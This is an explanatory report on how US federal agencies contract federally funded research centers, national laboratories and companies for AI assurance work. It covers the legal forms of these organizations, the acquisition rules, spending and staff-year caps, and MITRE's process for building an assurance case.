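# AI assurance work at federally funded research centers, national laboratories and government contractors

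## What these organizations are and what AI assurance means

Federal agencies in the United States often hire outside organizations to find out whether an AI system is fit for use. For example, an Army office might want to field a program that identifies vehicles in drone video. Before soldiers rely on it, the office has to know how many vehicles the program misses, whether it still works in fog or over snow, and whether an enemy could fool it with a pattern painted on a roof. An office that normally buys trucks and radios may not employ anyone who can collect test footage, attack the program and say how much confidence the results justify.

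AI assurance is the general name for finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks to establish grounds for confidence in its use. A government office can hire a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a university-affiliated research center (UARC), a national laboratory or a commercial contractor to do this work. The names overlap and outsiders easily confuse them, but an organization's legal form affects who may hire it, what data it may access and what else it may sell.

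### Four kinds of performer

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research center that a contractor runs for a federal agency, its sponsor, under a long-term agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, reserves FFRDCs for a "special long-term research or development need" that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Gallo (2026) counts 41 FFRDCs in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report. The Department of Energy sponsors 16, and the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, sponsors 10.

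These centers differ from other contractors in their special access to data and their long life. A center may see sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data. In return, it must disclose its activities to its sponsor and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. Its contract runs for up to five years, but the sponsor can keep renewing it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. The access could be very useful for AI testing, because a vendor that would never show its training data to a rival has less reason to fear showing it to a center that is not allowed to make products.

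Each of the 15 UARCs sits inside a university and has a similar long-term tie to a part of the Defense Department. Gallo notes that a UARC must include education in its mission and has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for contracts. The best known is the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a division of Johns Hopkins University. Johns Hopkins APL's *About APL* (2025) names the Navy as the laboratory's sponsor, though APL also works for NASA, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

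A university can host both an FFRDC and a UARC, so university affiliation alone does not show which type a center is. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs Lincoln Laboratory, which is an FFRDC, and houses the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies, which is listed as a UARC in the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* listing.

In this report, a national laboratory is a Department of Energy research laboratory such as Los Alamos, Sandia or Oak Ridge. All the national laboratories relevant here are also FFRDCs. They are treated separately because they answer to the Energy Department and are not subject to the annual cap that Congress puts on staff-years at Defense Department centers. Lincoln Laboratory, despite its name and size, is not a national laboratory in this sense.

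A commercial contractor is a for-profit company that competes for government work, such as Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, or Scale AI, which supplies data and testing for AI models. A contractor has no sponsor or special standing, and it may sell AI products as well as test them. Companies also run some FFRDCs, so the distinction between the two is not always clear. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists a Honeywell subsidiary as the operator of Sandia and Leidos Biomedical Research as the operator of the government's cancer laboratory at Frederick, Maryland.

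People often call MITRE an FFRDC. It is a nonprofit company that operates six of them, and MITRE's *R&D Centers* names a separate sponsor for each:

- the National Security Engineering Center, for the Defense Department
- the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development, for the Federal Aviation Administration
- the Center for Enterprise Modernization, for the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, with three co-sponsoring agencies
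- the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, for the Department of Homeland Security
- the Health FFRDC, for the Department of Health and Human Services
- the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)

The last two appear in the government's own list under older names, the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare and the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. RAND, another nonprofit, runs four centers, and the Institute for Defense Analyses runs three. The distinction between company and center affects contracts. For instance, the ban on competing with private firms applies to the center but not to its parent organization.

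A philanthropically funded organization is a nonprofit that gets most of its funding for AI governance or evaluation work from foundations and donors. No agency sponsors that work, so the organization chooses its own questions, but it has no standing right to the government data that an FFRDC may see.

### Wartime origins and the three types of FFRDC

The arrangement dates from the Second World War. The government needed scientists quickly, and officials believed that its pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit and keep them, so it had contractors run laboratories. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began this way, as part of the atomic bomb project. APL opened on March 10, 1942, three months after the United States entered the war, to help ships defend themselves against aircraft. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *80+ Years of Game-Changing Impact*, the laboratory's engineers built a fuze with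 a small radar inside, which made anti-aircraft shells far more effective, and the government and the university decided to continue the relationship after the war.

Gallo also mistakenly lists Lincoln Laboratory among the wartime foundations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates its start to 1951, when its job was to build the country's first air defense system; the wartime body was a forerunner, the MIT Radiation Laboratory. MITRE grew out of Lincoln. By 1958 SAGE, the computer network at the heart of the air defense system, was moving from experiment to daily military operation, and concern was growing about how such work fitted a university's mission. MITRE, a new nonprofit, took over the system engineering, and by its own account its first technical director arrived with 485 other Lincoln employees. Its original job was therefore to work between the armed services and the firms that built their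 equipment, and to make sure that the whole system worked. Agencies now want something similar from it for AI systems.

The number of centers has long been stable. *Defense Research and Development* (1995), a report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted 39 in fiscal year 1993, ten of them under the Defense Department. The department still has ten, and Congress has barred it every year since 1993 from creating more. The ban would be an obstacle to a new defense FFRDC for AI testing, and in practice AI work goes to existing centers.

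The Defense Department sorts FFRDCs into three types, and the National Science Foundation uses the same types for FFRDCs across the government. The 26 research and development laboratories invent and prototype new technology. They include Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and all 16 of the Energy Department's centers. The 10 study and analysis centers, such as RAND's National Defense Research Institute, give independent advice on policy and strategy. The 5 systems engineering and integration centers help agencies write technical requirements, choose designs and check that complex systems do what they should. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center is the largest of the 5.

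For the vehicle-spotting program, a laboratory might develop a new way to detect doctored images, a study center might advise on whether the Army should buy such programs at all, and a systems engineering center might write the performance requirements and verify that the product meets them. Only the official description of systems engineering centers includes testing and verification, and MITRE runs four of the five centers of that type. This probably partly explains why MITRE comes up so often in AI assurance. The labels are only a rough guide, though. MITRE's aviation center counts as a laboratory and its health center as a study center, and the laboratories also do plenty of testing.

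### How large they are

The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on R&D in fiscal year 2025, and the federal government paid for 98.4% of it, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Twelve centers spent more than $1 billion each, for a combined $25.5 billion.

The amounts below come from the same survey's table for individual centers, *Total and federally financed R&D expenditures*. The amounts for MITRE, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses are the totals for each company's centers. APL is not an FFRDC, so that survey does not cover it. Its figure is a year older and comes from the statistics center's survey of universities, *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026).

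| Organization | What it is | Sponsor | R&D spending, FY 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Nonprofit company with six FFRDCs | Defense and five civilian sponsors | 2,288 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Nonprofit company with three FFRDCs | Defense (two centers), National Science Foundation | 345 |
| RAND | Nonprofit company with four FFRDCs | Defense (three centers), Homeland Security | 236 |
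| Lincoln Laboratory | FFRDC run by MIT | Defense | 1,504 |
| Software Engineering Institute | FFRDC run by Carnegie Mellon | Defense | 157 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | UARC, part of Johns Hopkins | Navy | 2,550 (FY 2024) |
| Sandia | National laboratory run by a Honeywell subsidiary | Energy | 4,668 |
| Los Alamos | National laboratory run by Triad National Security | Energy | 4,077 |
| Oak Ridge | National laboratory run by UT-Battelle | Energy | 2,287 |
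| Lawrence Livermore | National laboratory run by Lawrence Livermore National Security | Energy | 2,180 |
| Pacific Northwest | National laboratory run by Battelle | Energy | 1,631 |
| Idaho | National laboratory run by Battelle Energy Alliance | Energy | about 1,530 (implied) |
| Argonne | National laboratory run by UChicago Argonne | Energy | 1,248 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | National laboratory run by the University of California | Energy | 1,231 |

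These figures cover all R&D, and no public figure isolates AI assurance. The statistics center asks each FFRDC who paid for its research, whether the research was basic, applied or developmental, what kinds of cost it involved and how many people did it, but not how much of the work concerned AI or AI testing. Sandia's $4.7 billion covers weapons engineering and much else, so it may well have a smaller AI assurance team than an organization a tenth its size. An official should therefore ask how large the team is rather than judge by the size of the laboratory.

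Some of the figures are unreliable even as measures of R&D. In fiscal year 2024, Idaho National Laboratory began counting nearly all its work except manufacturing and security as R&D, which helped raise its reported total by $964 million in one year. The survey has no separate 2025 figure for Idaho, so the table uses the subtotal for nonprofit-run centers minus the figures for the other centers in that group.

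APL reported $2,550 million of R&D spending for fiscal year 2024. The statistics center's *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development* lists only $1,294 million of R&D obligations that federal agencies reported to APL for the same year. Spending and obligations are different measures reported by different people, but a gap that wide is a reason to be cautious about both figures. APL is much larger than the other UARCs on either measure, and it received 59% of the R&D obligations that agencies reported for all 15.

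Federally funded R&D at MITRE's five centers for civilian agencies fell by about a fifth, from $968 million in fiscal year 2024 to $760 million in 2025, while R&D at its defense center grew slightly. These figures cover all kinds of R&D, and nothing in the data ties the drop to AI work.

### The vocabulary of assurance

MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025) defines AI assurance as the process of discovering, assessing and managing a system's risks throughout its life so that it works effectively and benefits its stakeholders. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the process of assurance from its product. The product, which is assurance in the strict sense, is "grounds for sufficient confidence" that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, as long as it operates within its defined scope.

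Under that definition, if the scope of the vehicle-spotting program is daylight video from one type of camera, confidence in the program does not extend to night flights. No system is free of risk, so somebody with authority also has to decide how much risk is "unacceptable."

Kapusta and colleagues define their other terms on this basis. An assurance claim is a statement that the people concerned must have enough confidence in, for example that the program finds at least 95 of every 100 vehicles in daylight. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. In this example, the evidence would include test scores, and the argument would have to explain why the test footage resembles what the drones will see. An assurance plan sets out how the team intends to establish assurance, which it must then maintain after the system is fielded. A system counts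 as assured only once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so no test score makes a system assured automatically.

The paper takes its risk terms from the military's system safety standard. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as fog on the lens. A mishap is an event that results in harm, such as a convoy driving into an ambush because the program missed the vehicles waiting for it. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

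Several neighboring words turn up in contracts and are not interchangeable with assurance:

- *Assurance* is the whole effort to find and manage a system's risks, up to and including the argument that it is fit for use.
- *Test and evaluation* measures a system's performance and failures and judges from the results whether it meets its requirements.
- An *audit* checks a system, or the organization behind it, against fixed criteria such as a law, a standard or a written policy.
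- *Red-teaming* puts people in the role of an attacker and has them try to make the system fail or misbehave.

Tests, audits and red teams supply evidence for an assurance case. If an agency asks for "assurance" in a contract but pays only for a week of red-teaming, it will get a list of failures and no judgment about whether the system is ready.

Agencies have tested software for decades, but Kapusta and colleagues argue that AI requires a larger effort because it breaks the assumptions behind conventional testing. A small change in the input can change the output drastically. Testers often cannot collect enough data to cover the conditions that matter, and the system's behavior may change after deployment because its developers retrain it or because the world stops resembling the training data. This argument slightly overstates the contrast with ordinary software, since nobody tests a large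 conventional program exhaustively either. But an engineer can usually read conventional code and reason about untested cases. That is much harder with a neural network, so assurance depends more on the evidence.

Their other argument concerns how the Defense Department divides its reviews among separate groups for performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics. A penetration-testing team may check a robot's software for common vulnerabilities but not test its camera with a doctored image. The safety board, meanwhile, may confirm that the mechanical parts are reliable without considering that such an image could send the robot the wrong way. Each group could approve the robot by its own criteria without anyone examining how a security weakness might make it unsafe. This scenario is hypothetical but plausible, and it explains why the framework asks for a single argument that covers all the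 reviews.

One author of that paper works at MITRE, one at APL and the other five in the Defense Department's AI office. MITRE also runs an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which MITRE itself credits, in *AI Assurance*, with setting "the gold standard" in the field. The organizations that do assurance work for the government thus also help write the definitions the government will use to judge that work. This is hard to avoid when most of the expertise is outside the agencies, but an official who reads "assured" in a center's report should check which definition the center used and who accepted the assurance case.

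## Choosing an organization and putting the work on contract

Once an official knows what evidence an AI system needs, they have to decide who will produce it. The Army office with the vehicle-spotting program could use its own staff, hire a company, or go to a center that has special access to data and sells no products. It should consider them in that order, because the acquisition rules reserve the centers for work that agency staff and companies cannot do as effectively.

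### Whether the job needs a center at all

Some of the work must stay inside the government. The Department of Defense's *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), the instruction that governs the department's centers, bars their staff from "inherently governmental functions", which only federal officials may perform. Accepting the risk that the program will miss some vehicles is almost certainly one of these functions. The instruction also forbids offices from using a center's staff in place of government employees or ordinary support contractors, so an office with two vacant testing posts cannot fill them with MITRE engineers.

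The office also needs at least one employee who can judge the result. An agency that sets up an FFRDC must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the center's work, and an office that commissions a single test needs such expertise for the same reason. If a center reports that the program found 96% of vehicles, someone in the office has to notice that all the footage came from one desert in June and that the result may not hold elsewhere or in other seasons.

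Companies can do work that takes skill but no privileged access, such as labeling 50,000 video frames, scanning software for known vulnerabilities, or running a published benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers). Several firms could probably bid for any of these jobs.

The case for an FFRDC is stronger when the test depends on data that vendors keep confidential. Suppose the office wants to compare detection programs from three vendors and inspect the training data behind each. An FFRDC has no product of its own to favor. A testing firm that sells a detector would have a reason to score the others low, and a firm that has no detector today might launch one next year.

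The official can divide a single assurance effort so that a company labels the footage, a center compares the vendors' programs, and a government employee decides whether the risk is acceptable. Dividing the work takes more coordination, but the office avoids paying for privileged access that most of the tasks do not need.

### What the acquisition rule requires

For decades the governing rule was section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of the regulation, moves the rule to a new Subpart 35.4, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has published a comparison of the old and new section numbers. Officials will probably see both numbers for some time, because the new text is a "deviation", which agencies can use before the formal rulemaking. The Department of Energy (2025) has posted the new text, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project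 Sponsor Guide* (2026) still cites 35.017.

| Subject | Old number | New number | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | 35.017 | 35.402 | Special access to data, employees and facilities; independence; no organizational conflicts of interest; full disclosure to the sponsor |
| Sponsoring agreement | 35.017-1 | 35.403 | A written purpose; no competing with companies for federal contracts; terms of up to five years |
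| Setting up a center | 35.017-2 | 35.404 | A check that other sources cannot meet the need; at least 90 days' public notice; expertise in the agency to judge the work |
| Using a center | 35.017-3 | 35.405 | Work that fits the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency |
| Renewing a center | 35.017-4 | 35.407 | A review of the need, the alternatives, the center's performance and its costs |

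The Defense Department's instruction provides for a center's special access only "to the maximum extent practicable and as permitted by law", and a pilot program for sharing sensitive information with some centers was due to lapse in December 2020. An office that wants a center to examine a vendor's training data should therefore check that its contract with the vendor allows the government to share that data with the center.

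Because of the ban on competing, an official cannot put a center and companies into the same competition. A center may answer a request for information about its capabilities, unless its sponsor forbids it. In practice, the official has to choose between a center and companies before asking for bids, and has no competing price to compare with the center's.

The exemption from competition comes from a separate law, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. Gallo explains that the act generally requires open competition but lets agencies skip it to establish or maintain an essential research or engineering capability at an FFRDC. The exemption can cover the choice of who runs a center as well as individual tasks. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) lists a sole-source contract for the center that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs for the National Security Agency.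 The contract dates from March 2016, is worth about $713 million, and has a five-year base period and a five-year option.

Agencies use the exemption differently. The Energy Department decides case by case whether to hold a competition to run a laboratory, and in 2018 it awarded Los Alamos to a new operator because of concerns about the previous one's performance, including safety. The department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also found that the new operators had mostly done no better than the old ones.

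### From request to task order at an FFRDC

Lincoln Laboratory's guide explains how a Defense Department office gets a project onto the laboratory's contract. The guide calls the office that wants the work a "sponsor". In this report, that office is the customer, and "sponsor" still means the agency responsible for the center, which for Lincoln Laboratory is the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. An Air Force contracting office at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts runs the contract for the sponsor. The contract already sets the general terms, so each new project needs only a task order.

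For unclassified work the steps are:

1. The customer checks whether an existing project covers the work. Lincoln describes the scope of each project in what it calls the Grey Book. If one fits, the customer can add money and a task to it. If none does, the laboratory opens a new project with its own four-digit number.
2. The customer and the laboratory write a statement of work. It describes the near-term tasks and identifies any sensitive unclassified information. The customer may not add contract terms to it.
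3. Together they write the Grey Book summary, which sets the project's broad technical scope and becomes an attachment to the task order.
4. A government employee signs a technical assessment that accepts the scope, the total estimated cost and the estimated duration.
5. The customer sends a funding document. The money normally comes from the budget for research, development, test and evaluation, and any other kind requires a signed justification.
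6. The Air Force office's program, finance, contracting and legal staff review the complete package, and the contracting officer issues the task order. No work may begin before then.

Classified projects also need a special checklist and two more days for financial review. The summary sent to the contracting office may then give only the project number and the word "Classified".

According to the Department of Defense, each center's primary sponsor approves all of the center's work. The work generally has to fall within the mission and competencies in the center's sponsoring agreement. Any federal agency may ask Lincoln Laboratory for work, but the laboratory chooses which projects to take.

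Of the two documents in steps 2 and 3, the statement of work is not contractually binding, while the Grey Book summary is part of the task order. An office that wants a full assurance case, and not only test scores, should therefore say so in the summary. The summary should also cover repeat tests, because the vendor will probably retrain its program and work outside the agreed scope requires a new project. Tests in which soldiers operate the system may count as research on human subjects, which can add reviews and time.

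Lincoln Laboratory works on a cost-reimbursement basis and charges no fee. The customer pays for the laboratory's effort regardless of what the test finds, and must sign a new assessment if the estimated cost changes.

### How the route differs for other performers

The Department of Defense's 2010 management plan for UARCs separates three roles. A primary sponsor carries out the department's policies for the center, a contracting office awards the contract, and a "tasking activity" needs the work and pays for it. Several contracting offices can hold contracts with the same UARC. Gallo notes that a UARC's primary sponsor oversees policy and contracts, while the primary sponsor of a defense FFRDC must approve all work before it goes on contract. An Army office that wants to hire the Applied Physics Laboratory may therefore need one fewer approval than it would for a defense FFRDC. It can still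 award the work without competition, under a legal exception for essential research capabilities.

National laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so the Army office needs that department's agreement. The usual legal basis is the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. The Army office prepares a formal finding that the purchase is justified, documents that the work will not compete with private industry, and sends both to the Energy Department. An FFRDC may work for an agency other than its sponsor only if the private sector cannot do the work. Under the rewritten rule, the office may also contract directly with the laboratory if the Energy Department permits, but it must then comply with the competition rules itself.

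Work for other agencies is common at Energy Department laboratories. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory spent $1,602 million of federal R&D money in fiscal year 2025. Agencies other than the Energy Department provided 23% of it, including $233 million from Defense and $80 million from Homeland Security. The share at Oak Ridge was 14%. Gallo reports that the Energy Department requires an in-depth review before it approves outside work at an Office of Science laboratory if that work is "20% above" the laboratory's operating budget. Read literally, that means 120% of the budget, and neither laboratory comes close, so the threshold may be 20% of the budget. An official can ask the department which reading is correct.

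To hire a company, the office normally runs a competition. Under the rewritten FAR, a contracting officer seeking R&D sends the solicitation to technically qualified firms. The firms describe their approach, identify the technical uncertainties and propose ways to resolve them. The office then weighs each firm's understanding of the job, quality of ideas, staff, experience and facilities. Price matters but does not usually decide the award. In a simpler method, the broad agency announcement, an agency invites varied research ideas and experts review each one separately. This method suits research on how to detect doctored images, but agencies may not use it for work tied to a specific system, such as testing one vendor's product. No sponsor vouches for a company's independence, so the contracting office has to look for conflicts of interest itself.

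### The yearly cap on defense centers

Congress limits how much FFRDC labor the Defense Department may buy each year, so a defense office with an approved project and the money for it may still be unable to use a center. The labor is usually measured in staff-years of technical effort, each roughly 1,800 hours (a paid year of 2,080 hours less holidays and leave). The exact number affects comparisons between quotations, so an official should ask each center how many hours it counts in a staff-year.

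The U.S. Congress now sets the limit in dollars. Section 8026 of the defense appropriations for fiscal year 2026 allows at most $2,886.3 million for the centers' "professional technical staff-related costs", including at most $461.3 million for the study and analysis centers. These figures are from the bill as the House passed it. The resulting law is dated February 3, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The section also requires the department to report how many staff-years it will allot to each center in fiscal year 2027.

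The cap covers only part of the Defense Department's spending at FFRDCs. FFRDCs of all kinds spent $7.1 billion of the department's R&D money in fiscal year 2025, far more than the 2026 cap. Much of the difference probably arises because the cap counts only staff-related costs, exempts the national and military intelligence programs, and does not apply to national laboratories. It does not apply to UARCs either, so an Army office that cannot get time at MITRE's defense center could take the same money to the Applied Physics Laboratory or Sandia.

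A $2 million test would use less than 0.1 percent of the cap, so the national total is unlikely to block it. The way the department divides that total is more likely to be the constraint. A deputy director for research and laboratories allots staff-years to each primary sponsor and sets a matching limit on funding. Once a center has used up its share, another customer's project has to wait or displace other work.

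According to Gallo, officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers was "significantly greater" than the cap and that they were deferring some work to later years. This is good evidence that the cap constrains the work, but it is eight years old and comes from the people who wanted more of the centers' time. It does not show how long the queue was or how much of the deferred work needed a center. The cap is also supposed to leave some demand unmet so that the department sets priorities. The Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business leaders, questioned how well this worked, writing in 2016 that it was unclear how much rigor went into the allocation.

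Delays can be especially harmful for AI because a vendor may replace its model before a deferred test begins, leaving the office to test a product that soldiers no longer use. Before writing the statement of work, it makes sense to ask whether the center has staff-years left.

### What $2 million buys

A team at an FFRDC has no simple public price, but the centers' total R&D spending, $31.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, is a rough starting point for estimating one. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Headcount and FTEs of R&D personnel at federally funded research and development centers* puts their R&D workforce that year at 76,559 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time employees as one.

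$31,833 million ÷ 76,559 = about $416,000 per full-time equivalent

At that average, $2 million pays for 4.8 people for a year. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the rate is about $231 an hour.

This average is a poor guide to the cost of a software team. The spending covers equipment, software, subcontracts and overhead as well as salaries, and much of it pays for spacecraft, nuclear weapons research and large scientific machines. A group that tests image-recognition software needs little of that, so its cost per person could be well below the average. But the workforce figure includes 18,870 technicians and 19,999 support staff. Dividing the same spending by the 37,690 researchers alone gives about $845,000 each, and at that rate $2 million would pay for fewer than two and a half researchers. A team of only senior specialists would also cost more in salaries than the typical mix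 of staff.

The centers do not generally publish labor rates that the official could use instead of the average, so the official has to ask for an estimate that separates labor from other costs. As an invented example, suppose a center charges $350,000 per staff-year, including overhead, and the vehicle test needs $600,000 of drone flights and image labeling. The remaining $1.4 million buys four staff-years. If the Army already has suitable footage and can label it cheaply, the same budget buys well over five. At Lincoln, the estimate should also include the facilities modernization charge, which the laboratory calculates separately for each project.

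### The dispute over competition with companies

Companies have long argued that the government sends too much work to FFRDCs. The Professional Services Council, the trade association for firms that sell technical services to the government, said in a 2012 report summarized by Gallo that private firms were at least as good as the centers at systems engineering. It accepted that agencies had once favored the centers to avoid conflicts of interest, but argued that a 2009 reform of weapons buying had since produced a sizable number of independent, conflict-free engineering firms. Defense Daily's *Association Concerned That New DHS FFRDC Might Take Work From Private Sector* reports that the council later objected to a planned Homeland Security center because the center's planned functions were widely available from companies.

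The council's members would gain if its argument prevailed, but Pentagon advisers have agreed with part of it. The Defense Science Board (1996) recommended reserving the centers for work that needs their special attributes and opening the rest to competition. Twenty years later, the Defense Business Board concluded that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. It still saw sound reasons to use a center in many cases, such as those involving potential conflicts of interest, confidential competitive information, or deep historical knowledge that companies lack.

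These exceptions cover a good deal of AI assurance. Comparing rival vendors' models involves confidential information, and a tester with its own AI products has an obvious conflict of interest. The council itself has acknowledged that FFRDCs maintain laboratories and specialized test facilities that neither the government nor for-profit firms can match. But neither exception applies to a routine test on public data, and the firms that build AI models may well have stronger engineers than a center. Gallo's survey of the dispute cites no study comparing the cost and quality of the same job done by a center and a company. Without such a study, the official has to decide based on what the task requires.

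The conflict-of-interest argument for the centers also has a weak point, because a center that sells no products can still benefit when its advice leads to more work for itself. If a center writes the performance requirements for the vehicle-spotting program and then recommends two more years of testing, it may be right, but it is also the organization most likely to get the contract. Congress raised a similar concern in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, when it told the department to review whether technical advisers, including FFRDCs and UARCs, gained unfair advantages from task orders awarded without competition.

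A related worry is "mission creep", the spread of a center's work beyond its original purpose or to new customers. AI makes this easy because almost any center can find an AI problem in its field, and a task may qualify under the FAR by matching the center's "special competency" alone. In 1995 a task force on the Energy Department's laboratories warned them against expanding into areas that others already covered well. Controls since then have included the cap on defense centers, the Energy Department's review of outside work, and agency approval of each center's annual research plan. The Defense Business Board wanted independent experts to review each defense center's mission and the quality of its work every seven to ten years.

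These controls apply to whole centers and yearly budgets, so much of the judgment about a single task falls to the office that requests it and the sponsor that approves it. The sponsor has a clear reason to use a center for help comparing three vendors' confidential training data, but not for four engineers to run the Army office's weekly test schedule, even if the software they test is AI.

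## Building the assurance case for one AI system

After the contracting officer issues a task order, the team has to decide what it needs to show about the system and what evidence would show it. MITRE published a four-step process for this in 2024 and tried it on five systems. MITRE describes one in detail, a prototype hospital robot. A clinician gives the robot a task, and it drives to the patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record.

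### The four steps and the hospital robot

The team first discovers assurance needs by studying what the system is for, where it will work, which people and other systems it will deal with, and how someone might misuse it. For the robot, this turned up needs that an ordinary safety review could easily miss. Patients and clinicians have to accept the robot, so wasting their time is a problem even if nobody gets hurt.

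Next, the team estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, using expert judgment, standard guidelines and early tests, and prioritizes the risks accordingly. MITRE judged many of the robot's risks unimportant but worried about two hazards. If the robot misidentified a patient, it would put vital signs in the wrong record, and a doctor might give the wrong treatment. Getting lost would mostly cause delays, but the team expected it to happen often.

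The team then evaluates the risks. Early in development, this may mean only watching people try a paper mock-up. When a system is close to deployment, the team needs to test each component and the whole system, and to run tests with users and in the working environment. Tests of the robot supported the initial estimates for both hazards.

A team can manage the risks by redesigning the system, restricting its use, training its users, or documenting and accepting the remaining risk. MITRE changed the robot's software so that it could record the wrong patient only if several unlikely, independent failures happened together. The team also added a separate positioning system, much like an indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location and detect when it was lost.

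The added parts could fail too, so the team repeated the steps with the completed robot, this time identifying 58 risks. The team tested the robot offline, in simulation, on the real hardware and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although it found components it could still improve.

The pilot is decent evidence that the process can find problems early enough to change a design. It is weaker evidence about the robot because MITRE doesn't report the number of trials or the error rates, so a reader cannot check what "adequately controlled" means. MITRE developed the robot itself, whereas a center that assesses a vendor's product may get less information and have no power to change the design.

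The four steps fill in the assurance plan, which stays with the system for its whole life. It has 13 components in three groups:

| Part of the plan | What it contains | When the team fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Process management | The assurance activities, their resources and deadlines, the people who carry them out and approve them, and the organization's AI policies | While discovering needs |
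| System characterization | The mission problem and expected uses, the requirements, and the risk assessment | While discovering needs; the risk assessment grows in every later step |
| Life cycle assurance | Protocols for documentation, software versions, changes, reported issues, monitoring, and verification and validation | While managing risks |

MITRE wrote change management and other life cycle protocols for the robot as a demonstration but did not put them into operation, so the pilot cannot show whether they would work over years of software updates.

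### Finding risks by interview

*Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) provides a script for the start of the process. MITRE staff interview the person responsible for the system, preferably in two or three sessions. They first ask what the system does and what worries the person about it. They then show a chart with 11 categories of need, including safety, security, privacy and interpretability, and ask about any that have not come up. This order makes sense because a checklist at the start would probably shape the answers.

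The person then picks the needs of greatest concern, usually about six. For each one, they describe the worst credible result of neglecting it, rate its severity and likelihood on five-level scales, and say how much risk would be acceptable. A matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. The staff also ask how the risks might differ once the system is deployed, then write a report that ranks the needs.

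The protocol has two likelihood scales, one per year and one per use. The assessor chooses between them, and the choice can change the rating. Suppose a hospital's robots make 100 visits a day, or 36,500 a year, and misidentify a patient once in 2,000 visits. That likelihood is "very low" on the per-use scale but "high" on the yearly scale, because it means about 18 errors a year. The yearly scale gives a better idea of the harm when a system is heavily used.

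Cutting the list to six needs before rating them is also risky. Someone who has never seen a patient-identification error may rank it tenth, and the interviewer would then drop it without asking how bad it could be. Past cases could help correct this, but the case repository was still only planned when Ward and colleagues wrote. Until it held more than about 25 cases, staff were to rely on their own experience to find similar ones. An official can ask the center to list the dropped needs in its report, with a reason for dropping each.

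### What the pilots taught

The other four pilots covered a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope and a biometric system. All were quick, lightweight investigations.

The most useful lesson for a buyer is probably that a team can stop after any step and still deliver something valuable. The discovery step alone produces a description of the system and a breakdown of its assurance needs. An office with a small budget could buy only that step and use the results to write better requirements.

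MITRE also found that one harm can have several causes, each with its own likelihood, so fixing one cause may leave the others in place. The process took a lot of communication because developers, users and investigators had different priorities and used different terms. Teams also had to separate AI problems from ordinary compliance problems, such as meeting federal accessibility rules, because compliance needs other tools. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough specialist knowledge about the task, which limited the validity of the system's output in a way that no ready-made metric was likely to measure.

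The pilots took place in MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab. In 2024 the lab's resources included a searchable collection of metrics and datasets, a protected environment for testing applications of large language models, software for experiments with human users, and templates for assurance plans. MITRE's current page for the lab lists only Dioptra, a test platform, and ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI. An official who wants one of the 2024 resources would need to ask whether it is still available.

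### The claims-based framework of 2025

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues adapts MITRE's assurance plan, including its emphasis on risk, to Defense Department procedures. Its single top-level claim is that the system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, which is how the framework defines assurance. The team divides this claim into smaller ones and builds a case for each. For the robot, a smaller claim might be that it rarely records vital signs for the wrong patient.

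The work has three phases:

1. *Prepare for assurance.* The team describes the mission need and the system, including foreseeable misuse, and defines the claims. It also settles what evidence each claim needs, who will review and accept the case, and how to maintain assurance after fielding.
2. *Establish assurance.* The team assesses the system, analyzes the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, as many times as necessary. It then obtains a review of the assurance case and, finally, acceptance.
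3. *Maintain assurance.* The team monitors the system, collects reports from operators, controls software versions and responds to incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes, and a bad finding can send the system back to an earlier phase.

When the system is fielded, the team should have documentation of the system, an approved assurance plan and assurance cases that support the claims.

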